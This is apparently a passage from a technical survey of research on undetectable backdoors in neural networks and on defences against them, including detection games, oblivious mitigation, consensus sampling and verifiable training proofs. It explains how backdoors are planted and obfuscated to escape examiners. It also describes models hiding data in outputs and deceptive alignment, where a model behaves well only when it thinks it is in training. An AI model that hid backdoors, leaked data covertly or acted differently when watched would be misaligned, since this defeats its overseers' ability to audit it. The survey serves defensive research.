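The backwards method doesn't quite match honest training, because it is slightly more likely to produce weights that many lists of signs would balance. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test has an advantage much above √(m/n), and that a simple test, adding up the squares of the weights, comes close to this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is roughly 10 per cent if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, and reducing it to 1 per cent would require compression by a factor of about 10,000. In their demonstration on small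 pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values, for which the formula gives 57 per cent, so the theorem guarantees little there.

They also planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 neurons. The planted signs balanced the weights to within a few ten-billionths, while the best of three search algorithms got no closer than 0.03. Honest weights in a layer of that size could not be balanced nearly so precisely, so an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the planted key. Bogdanov and colleagues think that feasible tests may still be unable to detect it, but have not proved this.

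The key gives its owner less control than the earlier backdoors did. The owner can make the network ignore a particular pattern of changes but cannot choose the answer. A trainer could also use the key honestly, by revealing it to prove who trained the model.

| Construction | What the examiner has | Kind of model | Assumption | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Black-box access | Any classifier | One-way functions | Yes |
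| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | White-box access | One layer of random cosine features | Hard lattice problems | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | White-box access | One layer of random ReLU features | Hard planted-clique problem | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box access | Any network that its developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Yes |
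| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box access and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from finding such pairs | No |

### How close this comes to ordinary networks

Training an ordinary network changes the weights of every layer, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. This makes undetectability hard to prove, because it means that a backdoored model cannot be distinguished from a random draw from the distribution of honestly trained models.

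In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for standard pre-trained image classifiers, no efficient test can tell a backdoored version from a copy of the original with random noise added to some of its weights, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a fair detector should not reject the noisy copy because it gives the same answers as the original, provided those answers are clear-cut enough. A cautious buyer could still reject every model whose weights show signs of added noise, but would also turn away some harmless models.

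In the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones. The backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with ordinary trained ones, but they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable. They argue that every network that separates two classes already contains internal directions an attacker could exploit, so a backdoor need not add any structure that ordinary networks lack. None of the five defences they tested neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

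These constructions all require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness of training. An attacker who can only supply labelled examples, like a dishonest clinic, cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), this is because a model can acquire a backdoor from examples only by learning to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker could run the same training and obtain a detector just as accurate as the backdoor. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn, both the detector and the attack fail. Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. The theorem does not show how the defender would obtain the examples, and an attacker who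 rarely uses the trigger may leave very few.

What an audit can detect therefore depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who can only query a model can't rule out a backdoor, however many queries they make. An auditor who sees the weights would find an undisguised signature check, but not if the developer had obfuscated the model. This is a reason for auditors to refuse obfuscated models even when developers have legitimate secrets to protect. To prevent tampering with the random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Either approach works only if the client can also check that the trainer used those numbers.

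### Noticing the trigger when it arrives

An examiner who looks for a backdoor in advance has to consider every possible input. A monitor that runs alongside the model has an easier task, because it only needs to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier from an agreed class of rules.
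2. Chance picks an input from this distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with the honest classifier on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

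The defender sees the classifier's complete description and can draw samples from the attacker's distribution. A class of rules is *defendable* if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker.

The random trigger makes defence possible. Suppose each rule in the class refers exactly one scan. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could declare an honest rule that refers only the trigger, then deliver a backdoored rule that refers only some other random scan. Whether the defender received the honest rule or the backdoored one, it would see a rule that refers one random scan, together with a different scan that the rule does not refer. It could do no better than guess, even though this class has a VC dimension of only 1.

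If the defender has unlimited computing power, its lowest possible probability of losing is proportional to d × ε, where d is the VC dimension, up to the one half that comes from guessing. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect classifier, learns a new rule from them, and checks whether the new rule gives the same answer on the input in question. This is few enough inputs that the chance of the backdoored classifier being wrong on at least one of them is at most one in five. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With d = 25 and ε = one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses less than 0.04 per cent of the time.

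The method fails once ε is as large as 1/d. In the earlier example of 25 unrelated groups of patients, an attacker could reverse the answer for one group, which is 4 per cent of patients, and the other 24 groups would contain no evidence about the right answer for that group. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a very large network the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

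This defence can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever the class is efficiently PAC learnable. The converse is false, at least in an idealised model where every program can consult the same huge table of random answers. In that model, some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which contains every program that runs in a reasonable time on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, and turns an honest program into a backdoored one in two steps that no feasible test can notice:

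1. The honest classifier is an obfuscated program that computes its answers from a secret key. To anybody without the key, the answers look like coin tosses. The attacker replaces the key with one that works for every input except the trigger, and writes the correct answer for the trigger directly into the program. The program behaves exactly as before, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. The attacker reverses the written answer. The altered key reveals nothing about the correct answer for the trigger, so nobody can feasibly tell whether the program contains the right answer or the wrong one.

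An efficient defender who holds both the full program and the trigger can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. The theorem shows that no single defence works for every circuit, but a defence could still work for the circuits that ordinary training produces.

### Decision trees and the search for similar defences

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues show that, if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect small decision trees by counting the tests applied to each input, because an unusually high count is a sign of the backdoor trigger.

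Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a trillion, or about 1 in 2⁴⁰. A path of m questions fixes m of the input's values, so only 1 in 2ᵐ inputs follows it. If the trigger follows a path of j questions in the honest tree and k in the backdoored one, at least 1 in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ inputs follow both paths, and the two trees disagree on all of them. To keep the disagreement below ε, j + k must be at least 40, so at least one of the paths has 20 questions or more. The chance that a random input follows a path that long in the honest tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input's path reaches 20 questions, and the alarm will be wrong on at most about 0.1 per cent of random inputs, with or without a backdoor.

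This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it examines how the model arrived at its answer. They would like similar defences for more complex models, but an example by Thomas Read shows why this is difficult. He rewrote a logical formula with a backdoor so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Looking for gates with unusual inputs would therefore not reveal the trigger.

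Their interest in backdoors comes from *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently when it doesn't. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the trigger in deceptive alignment is not chosen at random. They also distrust defences that learn a replacement model, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but they think it could well produce models that are obfuscated in a looser sense. In that case, developers would have the advantage of access to the whole training process, which the game does not give the defender.

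### Progress on UK AISI's questions

UK AISI's research agenda lists six example questions about backdoors. Progress has been clearest on the question of how to build an undetectable backdoor that needs less special structure than a network of cosines. Goldwasser and colleagues' own ReLU construction already avoided cosines, but it had only one layer of random features. Bogdanov and colleagues have since extended the proofs to deep networks, and Choudhary and colleagues to standard image classifiers. There is still no proof for ordinary networks, without a fixed random layer, added noise or obfuscation.

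Further training cannot remove every backdoor, as the networks with a gradient of zero show. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it can remove the backdoors hidden in random features. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, further training weakened the backdoor in some models but not reliably. UK AISI also asks when defence is possible at all, and Kaneko's theorem gives a partial answer for backdoors that enter only through labels. The agenda's requests for better definitions of defendability and other methods of defence are too open-ended for any single theorem to settle.

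It appears to be still unknown whether any natural class of rules is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. UK AISI calls this question a central theoretical challenge. Small decision trees are not a confirmed example, because nobody knows whether they are efficiently learnable from random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues propose circuits with very few layers of gates as a candidate. Such circuits are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

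## Making a suspect model safe without finding the fault

Even if the hospital can't find out whether its classifier has a backdoor, it can still use the classifier safely for some tasks. If the right answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, the hospital can query the suspect model in a way that leaves the contractor almost no influence over the final answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for several kinds of pattern. The defence is called oblivious because it works the same way whether or not there is a backdoor.

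Oblivious defence queries a suspect model on inputs that look like random draws from the whole population. An accurate model has to be right on most of those. Randomised smoothing queries the model near the original input instead, so it cannot protect against a malicious trainer, who can make the model wrong everywhere near one patient's scan with hardly any loss of overall accuracy.

### What counts as a clean answer

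The defence is a program that can query the suspect model and, if necessary, use some clean labelled records. In the version of the definition that Vafa and colleagues teach, the program is secure if it meets three conditions for every suspect model that is accurate on average:

- For every input, including one that an attacker chose, its answer is statistically close to the answer of a simulator, a program that never has access to the suspect model.
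- Its answers are accurate on average.
- It costs much less than training a new model on clean records.

The first condition does not guarantee the right answer for each patient. The simulator could be a model the hospital trained honestly itself. That model would also make mistakes, but the contractor would not have chosen them. Without the third condition, the hospital could meet the definition by throwing away the suspect model and training a new one.

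The hospital can check the model's average accuracy on clean records, so it does not have to trust the contractor about that. The guarantee holds only if the right answers follow the pattern, which the hospital has to assume.

### Three points on a line

Suppose a calculator gives wrong results for a few sums that somebody chose in secret. To add x and y safely, we can pick a random number r, have the calculator compute (x + r) + (y − r), repeat this with other values of r and take the most common result. A fault planted at 20 + 22 then does no harm unless the random numbers produce that same question. This technique, *random self-reduction*, replaces one question that an attacker may have chosen with several random ones. It dates from the 1980s.

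The same idea works for polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. An example is arithmetic modulo 11, which uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and starts again at 0 after 10. Suppose the right answer for inputs a and b is ab + 4, a polynomial of degree 2. The hospital knows the degree but not the formula, and it wants the answer for (2, 3):

1. Draw a random direction, say (5, 1), and take one, two and three steps from (2, 3) in that direction. Modulo 11, this leads to (7, 4), (1, 5) and (6, 6).
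2. Query the model at these three points. If it is right at all of them, it returns 10, 9 and 7.
3. Along a line, a polynomial of degree 2 becomes a quadratic in the number of steps, and three values determine a quadratic. Its value at step 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 30 − 27 + 7 = 10, which is correct.
4. Repeat with new random directions and return the most common result.

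Because the direction is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any of the 121 possible inputs. If the model is wrong on at most 1/9 of all inputs, each query has at most a 1/9 chance of a wrong answer, so all three are right with probability at least 2/3. After 250 rounds, or 750 queries, the correct result has a majority with probability above 99.9999 per cent. This holds whichever inputs the contractor corrupted. For a polynomial of degree d, each round needs d + 1 points, and the model may be wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

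The method can save much work. A degree-2 polynomial in 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 coefficients, and learning it from scratch takes roughly as many examples. The number of queries the method needs for a clean answer does not depend on the number of inputs.

The definition treats the model as a fixed function. A contractor that runs the model on its own server could remember earlier queries, notice that three of them lie on a line and adapt its answers. The hospital would therefore need its own copy of the model.

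### From finite fields to real measurements

The procedure fails for inputs that are real numbers, such as blood values and pixel intensities. Modulo 11, adding a uniformly random number to any input gives a uniformly random input. With real numbers in a limited range, the sum may fall outside the range, where nobody has tested the model. Its distribution also depends on the original input, which the attacker may have chosen.

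Goldwasser and her co-authors solve this with *correlated sampling*, which works for inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region (one without dents or holes). Their algorithm draws several points on a random line through the patient's input so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region.

To achieve this, the algorithm has to choose points near the surface of the region much more often than points deep inside it. Suppose the region is a ball in 20 dimensions with the patient's input at its centre. The part within half the radius contains only about a millionth of the volume, so a contractor could make the model wrong throughout that part while causing errors on only about one in a million points in the ball. If the algorithm chose points evenly along the line, half of its queries would land there.

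This creates a precision problem, because models of real quantities are only approximately right. In many dimensions, nearly all the points in a region lie close to its surface, so the queries are far from the patient's input and close to one another. Extending a line through two such points back to the patient magnifies any error in their values. For a linear function of n inputs, the error grows by a factor of about n. For a polynomial of degree d, the factor in the theorem is about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2, ignoring constants. In that case, to get a drug dose right to within a milligram, the hospital would need a suspect model accurate to within about six nanograms on most inputs.

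The contractor can still choose the answer within the remaining margin of error. For linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues give a better method that assumes the errors in the true labels are random, not malicious. It uses clean records to estimate and subtract the bias the contractor introduced. The contractor can then make a patient's answer less precise, but cannot push it up or down on average.

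### Which patterns are covered, and whether language has one

For yes-or-no inputs, the same paper shows how to clean a whole model at once. Any rule on such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method covers rules in which every weight is either zero or fairly large. It queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from clean records alone. The contractor has no influence on the result, because any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities and the model isn't used to estimate the weights.

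The method covers shallow decision trees, up to about ten questions deep for 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no inputs. Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples alone, so the suspect model is useful. However, the theorem requires its error rate to be at most 1/(36n²) for n inputs, or one in 36 million for 1,000 inputs. The hospital would need tens of millions of clean records to confirm that.

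These methods must assume some structure in the right answers. If the right answers were independent coin tosses, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the right answer for the patient, and querying the model would be no better than collecting clean records. The methods also depend on the distribution of the inputs. Feldman proved in 2009 that queries cannot greatly reduce the number of examples needed for learning if a method has to work for every distribution. The theorems therefore assume a known distribution, usually a uniform one. Real scans are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that diagnoses follow a low-degree polynomial, so the hospital's classifier has no such guarantee.

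Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. To clean a chatbot's answer like this, the hospital would have to turn a question into several others that each look like a random question from an ordinary user, then work out the answer to the original question from the replies. Paraphrasing is not enough, because every paraphrase of a question about a certain drug is still about that drug, and a contractor that corrupted all answers on the subject would corrupt every reply. Smoothing has the same weakness with images.

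### When cleaning an answer also reveals an attack

If a cleaned answer differs from the model's own, the model was probably wrong about that patient. So mitigation also seems to provide detection, at least once the input has arrived. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies when this holds, assuming an honest trainer and an attacker who only chooses inputs.

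In this game, the trainer publishes a model, the attacker sends a batch of inputs and a defender responds. A defender using detection must raise an alarm whenever the published model gets too much of the batch wrong. A defender using mitigation may answer the batch itself, and needs to raise an alarm only if its own answers would be wrong. Both may raise alarms about ordinary inputs only occasionally.

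For classification, either defence can be turned into the other. A detector becomes a mitigator if it passes on the model's answers along with any alarm. A mitigator becomes a detector if it raises an alarm whenever too many of its answers differ from the model's. Each scan has only one right answer, so the mitigator and the model must differ whenever the mitigator is right and the model is wrong. On ordinary scans both are nearly always right, so they rarely differ. The conversion weakens the guarantee only by constant factors. For example, the error the detector tolerates rises from ε to 7ε.

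This reasoning fails for generative tasks. Two good summaries of the same medical file will almost never match word for word, so a difference between them does not indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each question has a level, such as 50, and includes a short cryptographic proof that its maker had access to that many different digital signatures. A correct answer is a similar item whose level exceeds the question's by at least the square root of the question's level, which here means 57 or more. The signatures come only from training examples, so a model trained on 10,000 examples cannot go far beyond level 10,000.

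The attacker starts with a level 1 question and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next question. After about 200 rounds, the level is too high for the model. The attacker then encrypts that question. Half of all ordinary questions in this task are encrypted too, so a detector cannot identify this one as unusually hard. A mitigator collects a few hundred new examples, which give it enough extra signatures to compute a correct answer without decrypting the question or detecting that it is unusually hard.

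The proof assumes unforgeable signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, so the theorem gives little indication of how often real tasks behave this way. But it rules out a general method for turning every mitigator for generative tasks into a detector. Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether the equivalence for classification still holds when the trainer is dishonest.

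### Limiting the influence of one document

Another way to get guarantees for generated text is to combine several models and release only what more than one of them could plausibly have written. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used this idea in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to keep models from reproducing protected works in their training data.

A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every protected work, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from a "safe" model trained without that work. The same bound holds for any set of outputs, such as all texts that closely resemble the work. If the safe model would write a certain passage by chance once in 10¹⁵ attempts, a model with k = 20 writes it at most about once in a billion. With k = 50, the bound on the passage's probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

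To build such a model, the developer splits the training data into two parts, so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each part. For any work, at least one model was not trained on it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign to it, then rescales these values so that they add up to 1 across all outputs.

Suppose that a user asks for a poem about autumn, and that only the first model has seen a certain protected poem:

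| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protected poem | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| New poem A | 30% | 40% | 30% | about 60% |
| New poem B | 20% | about 60% | 20% | about 40% |

The smaller probabilities add up to about one half. This total is called the *overlap* of the two models. Rescaling therefore doubles each probability, and k is 1. If the overlap were one in a billion, k would be about 30.

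Vyas and colleagues tested a related construction on a dataset of small photographs, to which they had added many copies of two images. Each of the two partial models memorised one of the images, but the combined model was very unlikely to produce either.

The definition follows US law, under which a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues do not claim to settle what counts as infringement. A court would still have to decide how large k may be, and the answer may differ between a poem and an image. The definition also does not address whether training on the work was lawful. It permits the model to copy a protected text that a user pastes into the prompt, because even the safe model would do so if asked. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because people do not blame a word processor for what its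 user pastes into it.

The technical objections are more serious. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable users to copy a work word for word. The definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not against many prompts, or against one prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. With k = 20, a user could in the worst case extract a passage containing 300 bits of information over 15 prompts by asking for the next piece each time. The construction also needs all copies of a work to be in the same part of the data, which is hard to ensure for texts that many websites quote.

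### Releasing only what several models would write

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, allow some of the models to be malicious, whereas near access-freeness assumes that the developer trains them all honestly. They are especially concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a security hole in a long program. A malicious model that produces such an output usually gives it a far higher probability than other models do.

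The user has k models, of which at least s are safe, but does not know which. *Consensus sampling* works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is not released, return to step 1. After R failed attempts, abstain.

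Suppose the hospital uses three models to write reports and at least two are safe, so k = 3 and s = 2. Models A and B are safe, while C hides patient data in the wording of its reports.

| Candidate report | Probability under A, B and C | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 75% |
| With hidden data | 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.0003% |

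The theorem bounds the probability of an unsafe output by R times the average probability for the s safest models. It holds for every possible definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one. In each round, the chance of generating a particular output is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the chance of release gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average for the safe models. Adding up the R rounds gives the bound. If the safe models produce a dangerous report one time in a million and R = 50, the combined system does so at most one time in 20,000.

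A larger R increases this risk but makes abstention rarer. If the two safe models overlap by at least 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is about 35 per cent for R = 10 and 0.5 per cent for R = 50. This limit on abstention requires a majority of safe models. The safety bound holds even without a safe majority, but the malicious models may then be able to force the system to abstain. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can reduce the worst-case risk without abstaining more often.

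For each answer, the attacker can only choose one of R outputs that the safe models could have written, or force an abstention. This choice conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 5.7 bits for R = 50. The leaks add up over repeated use, so in the worst case a dozen answers could reveal a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits.

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid such a card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 per cent.

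Independently trained language models may hardly overlap. If two models overlapped by 90 per cent on each word and the differences accumulated independently, they would overlap by less than 0.003 per cent on a 100-word answer, and the system would almost always abstain. The decline may be slower in practice, since a good model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began. Overlap is much easier to achieve for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small, trusted model could write the text while large models supply hints and check the result.

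The method also fails if the supposedly safe models share a fault. To plant a backdoor in the hospital's system, an attacker would have to put the same one into at least two of the three models, which may be difficult. But some jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, work on many models at once, and the method would not stop those. Consensus sampling also cannot prevent harm that builds up over several answers that are each harmless.

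*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling gives only partial control over risk. It proposes a variant that reintroduces detection by recording the acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and using them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

The guarantee also depends on correct probabilities in step 2. Suppose model C runs on its provider's server and the provider falsely reports a probability of zero for the report with hidden data. The average of the two smallest numbers is then 0.0000005 and the average of all three is about 0.00000067, so the chance of release rises to 75 per cent. The hospital must compute the probabilities itself or be able to check the provider's figures.

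## Making the provider prove its claims

Oblivious defence and consensus sampling can both fail if the contractor runs the model on its own server and lies about the results. The hospital could demand proof instead, and the existence of undetectable backdoors gives it another reason to do so. The contractor might make four different claims:

- The model is nearly as accurate as any rule of its kind.
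- The contractor trained it on the agreed data and in the agreed way.
- A particular answer came from this model.
- The answer is correct.

Proving one of these leaves the others open. For example, honest training can produce a poor model.

### Whether a better model was possible

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80 per cent accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80 per cent on a few thousand records, but another rule in the same class might reach 95 per cent. If the buyer knows that some rule in the class is perfect, they only have to check that the model makes few mistakes. Estimating its error rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, however rich the class is. Otherwise, the buyer also has to find out how accurate the best rule is, without searching for it.

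In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) named this task *PAC verification*. The contractor and the hospital both have access to data. They exchange messages, and then the hospital either accepts a model or rejects. If the contractor is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the hospital must accept a model whose error is within ε of the best rule's. If the contractor cheats, the probability that the hospital accepts a worse model must be at most δ, even if the contractor has unlimited computing power.

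The contractor can help by showing that no rule in a given class does much better than its own. Take rules of the form "refer if the blood marker is at least t". Suppose 10 per cent of all patients have a marker below 40 but need a referral, and another 10 per cent have a marker above 60 but do not need one. A threshold below 40 wrongly refers everyone in the second group, and a threshold of 40 or more misses everyone in the first. Every threshold therefore misclassifies at least 10 per cent of patients. The contractor sends these numbers, and the hospital checks the two percentages on a small sample. If the contractor's own rule has an error of 11 per cent, no threshold can beat it by more than about one percentage point. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*. It covers a whole class of rules, unlike the certificates for single predictions.

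They then combine d thresholds into one rule, for example one for each of d groups of patients. Checking d pairs of percentages one by one would take about d records, but the hospital can test the whole list at once by counting pairs of records that match. Suppose the contractor claims that 10,000 kinds of error are equally common. In a random sample of 500 errors, about 12 pairs should be of the same kind. If only half of the kinds ever occur, the sample will have about 25 such pairs. The hospital can notice this difference even though most kinds never appear in its sample.

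With this test, the number of records needed for verification grows with √d instead of d. Shafer gives a figure of about √d/ε²·⁵ records, whereas learning takes about d/ε². If d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, verification takes about 1.8 million records and learning takes about 400 million, ignoring constant factors.

The saving cannot be much larger. Shafer reports that, for every class with VC dimension d, a verifier that sees only random records needs at least about √d/ε² of them, or 400,000 in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which verifying takes about as many records as learning, if the accepted model must belong to the class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gets below the √d limit by assuming that identical inputs always have the same right answer and that the honest prover has unlimited computing power, which no real contractor has.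 Under these assumptions, about 1/ε records are enough, even for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

A verifier can also reduce the number of expensive labels it needs. Suppose that scans are plentiful but each confirmed diagnosis requires a biopsy. The hospital can send the contractor a large batch of scans to diagnose and hide among them some whose diagnosis it already knows. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that measuring a model's error to within η in this way takes about 1/η² diagnoses from the contractor but only about 1/η from the hospital. Measuring it to within one percentage point therefore takes about 10,000 diagnoses from the contractor and 100 from the hospital. A contractor that falsifies one diagnosis in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 hidden checks and a less than 1 per cent chance of passing 500.

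Goldwasser and colleagues also use hidden checks for rules that are sums of a few parities. A learner can learn these rules efficiently if it can ask for the right answer on inputs of its choice, but theorists believe that nobody can do so from random records. In their protocol, the hospital passes such questions to the contractor, arranged so that the hospital already knows the answers to a random subset.

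### Certificates that anyone can check

These protocols require the contractor to answer every customer's questions, and it may refuse. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) replace this exchange with a file that the developer publishes once. They consider algorithms that learn from averages, such as gradient descent, which uses the average gradient at each step.

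Each question depends on the earlier answers, so the algorithm can fit accidental features of its sample. To answer k such questions with precision τ, the best methods need about √k/τ² records. The published file lists all k answers, which fixes the questions before the user draws any data. The user can then check all the answers on a single sample of about log(k)/τ² records. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log(k) is about 14.

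The hospital checks the file on its own patients. If the file passes, the model is as valid for this hospital as one that the same algorithm would have learned from the hospital's data. If the developer's patients differed in a way that affected the algorithm's answers, the check fails. The method saves data but not computing time, because the hospital has to repeat the algorithm's steps. For algorithms that use random numbers, Ngo and Kim need an idealised hash function, and the algorithm may draw fresh randomness only a few times.

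Most of the classes with efficient protocols are still simple. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, added unions of separate rectangles to these classes, such as "refer if the patient is between 50 and 70 and the marker is between 40 and 60, or if …". Their method tests whether two populations differ in any way that a rule from a chosen class could detect. With 100 yes-or-no measurements, testing whether all combinations are equally common takes about 2⁵⁰ patients, but testing only for differences that a class with VC dimension 25 could detect takes about 10,000 at ε = 0.05, again ignoring constants.

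### Two providers who check each other

Sampling fails when both candidates are nearly perfect. If one model is wrong once in 100 million cases and another twice, the hospital would need hundreds of millions of diagnoses to see the difference. Canetti and colleagues solve this with two provers, such as rival companies that each promote their own model. At least one of them is honest, but the hospital does not know which. With high probability, the hospital picks a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. It needs the truth about only one input, so a single biopsy would do:

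1. The hospital ignores all inputs on which the two models agree, since these add equally to both error rates.
2. With the provers' help, it draws about 1 + 1/ε² random inputs on which the models disagree.
3. It asks both provers for the right answers to these inputs.
4. If they contradict each other, it finds out the truth about one disputed input. This exposes the liar, and the hospital believes the other prover about everything else.
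5. It chooses the model with fewer errors in the sample.

The second step is the hardest. Forty yes-or-no measurements give about a trillion possible inputs, and the models may disagree on only 50 of them. One prover states the number of disagreements in total and in each half of the inputs. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must be false too, and the rival points to that half. They divide that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single input is left, and the hospital can run both models on it. To draw a random disagreement, the hospital picks a number from 1 to 50, say 17, and asks for the 17th disagreement in a fixed order. The same halving procedure confirms that exactly 16 come before it.

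With a single prover, the hospital would need the truth about almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee. If some mistakes are worse than others, the factor with two provers rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

The honest prover may have to search all trillion inputs for disagreements. Canetti and colleagues prove, under a hardness assumption, that every general protocol with this kind of guarantee requires exponential work, even if everybody sees the weights. If the hospital tolerates a fixed additional error η, the provers only have to run the models on about (1 + 1/ε²)/η inputs. The hospital must know the distribution of its patients, and it has no protection if the two companies collude. A related protocol for ordinary computations is already in commercial use, with payments that reward provers for telling the truth.

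### Proving a computation without repeating it

Claims about how a model was trained, or where an answer came from, are claims about a computation. The hospital could check them by repeating the computation, but for that it would need the weights and a great deal of computing power. A *succinct zero-knowledge proof* is a short file showing that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. For a single answer, the method works as follows:

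1. The contractor publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short string that fixes them without revealing them, because nobody can feasibly find other weights that match it.
2. The contractor rounds the weights to whole numbers and writes the model's additions and multiplications as equations over a finite field. For an operation such as max(0, x), it shows that the input and output stand next to each other in an agreed table.
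3. Random challenges reduce all these equations to a claim about a few values.
4. The contractor proves that these values match the commitment, and the hospital checks this.

*VRMaaS* (2026) applies these steps to a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies the third step to a kind of transformer, working backwards from the output. Each number in a layer is a sum of terms that depend on the previous layer. The *sum-check protocol* turns a claim about such a sum into a claim about a single value computed from the previous layer.

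For example, let f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The contractor claims that the values of f at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 13.

1. The contractor adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 3. The hospital checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13.
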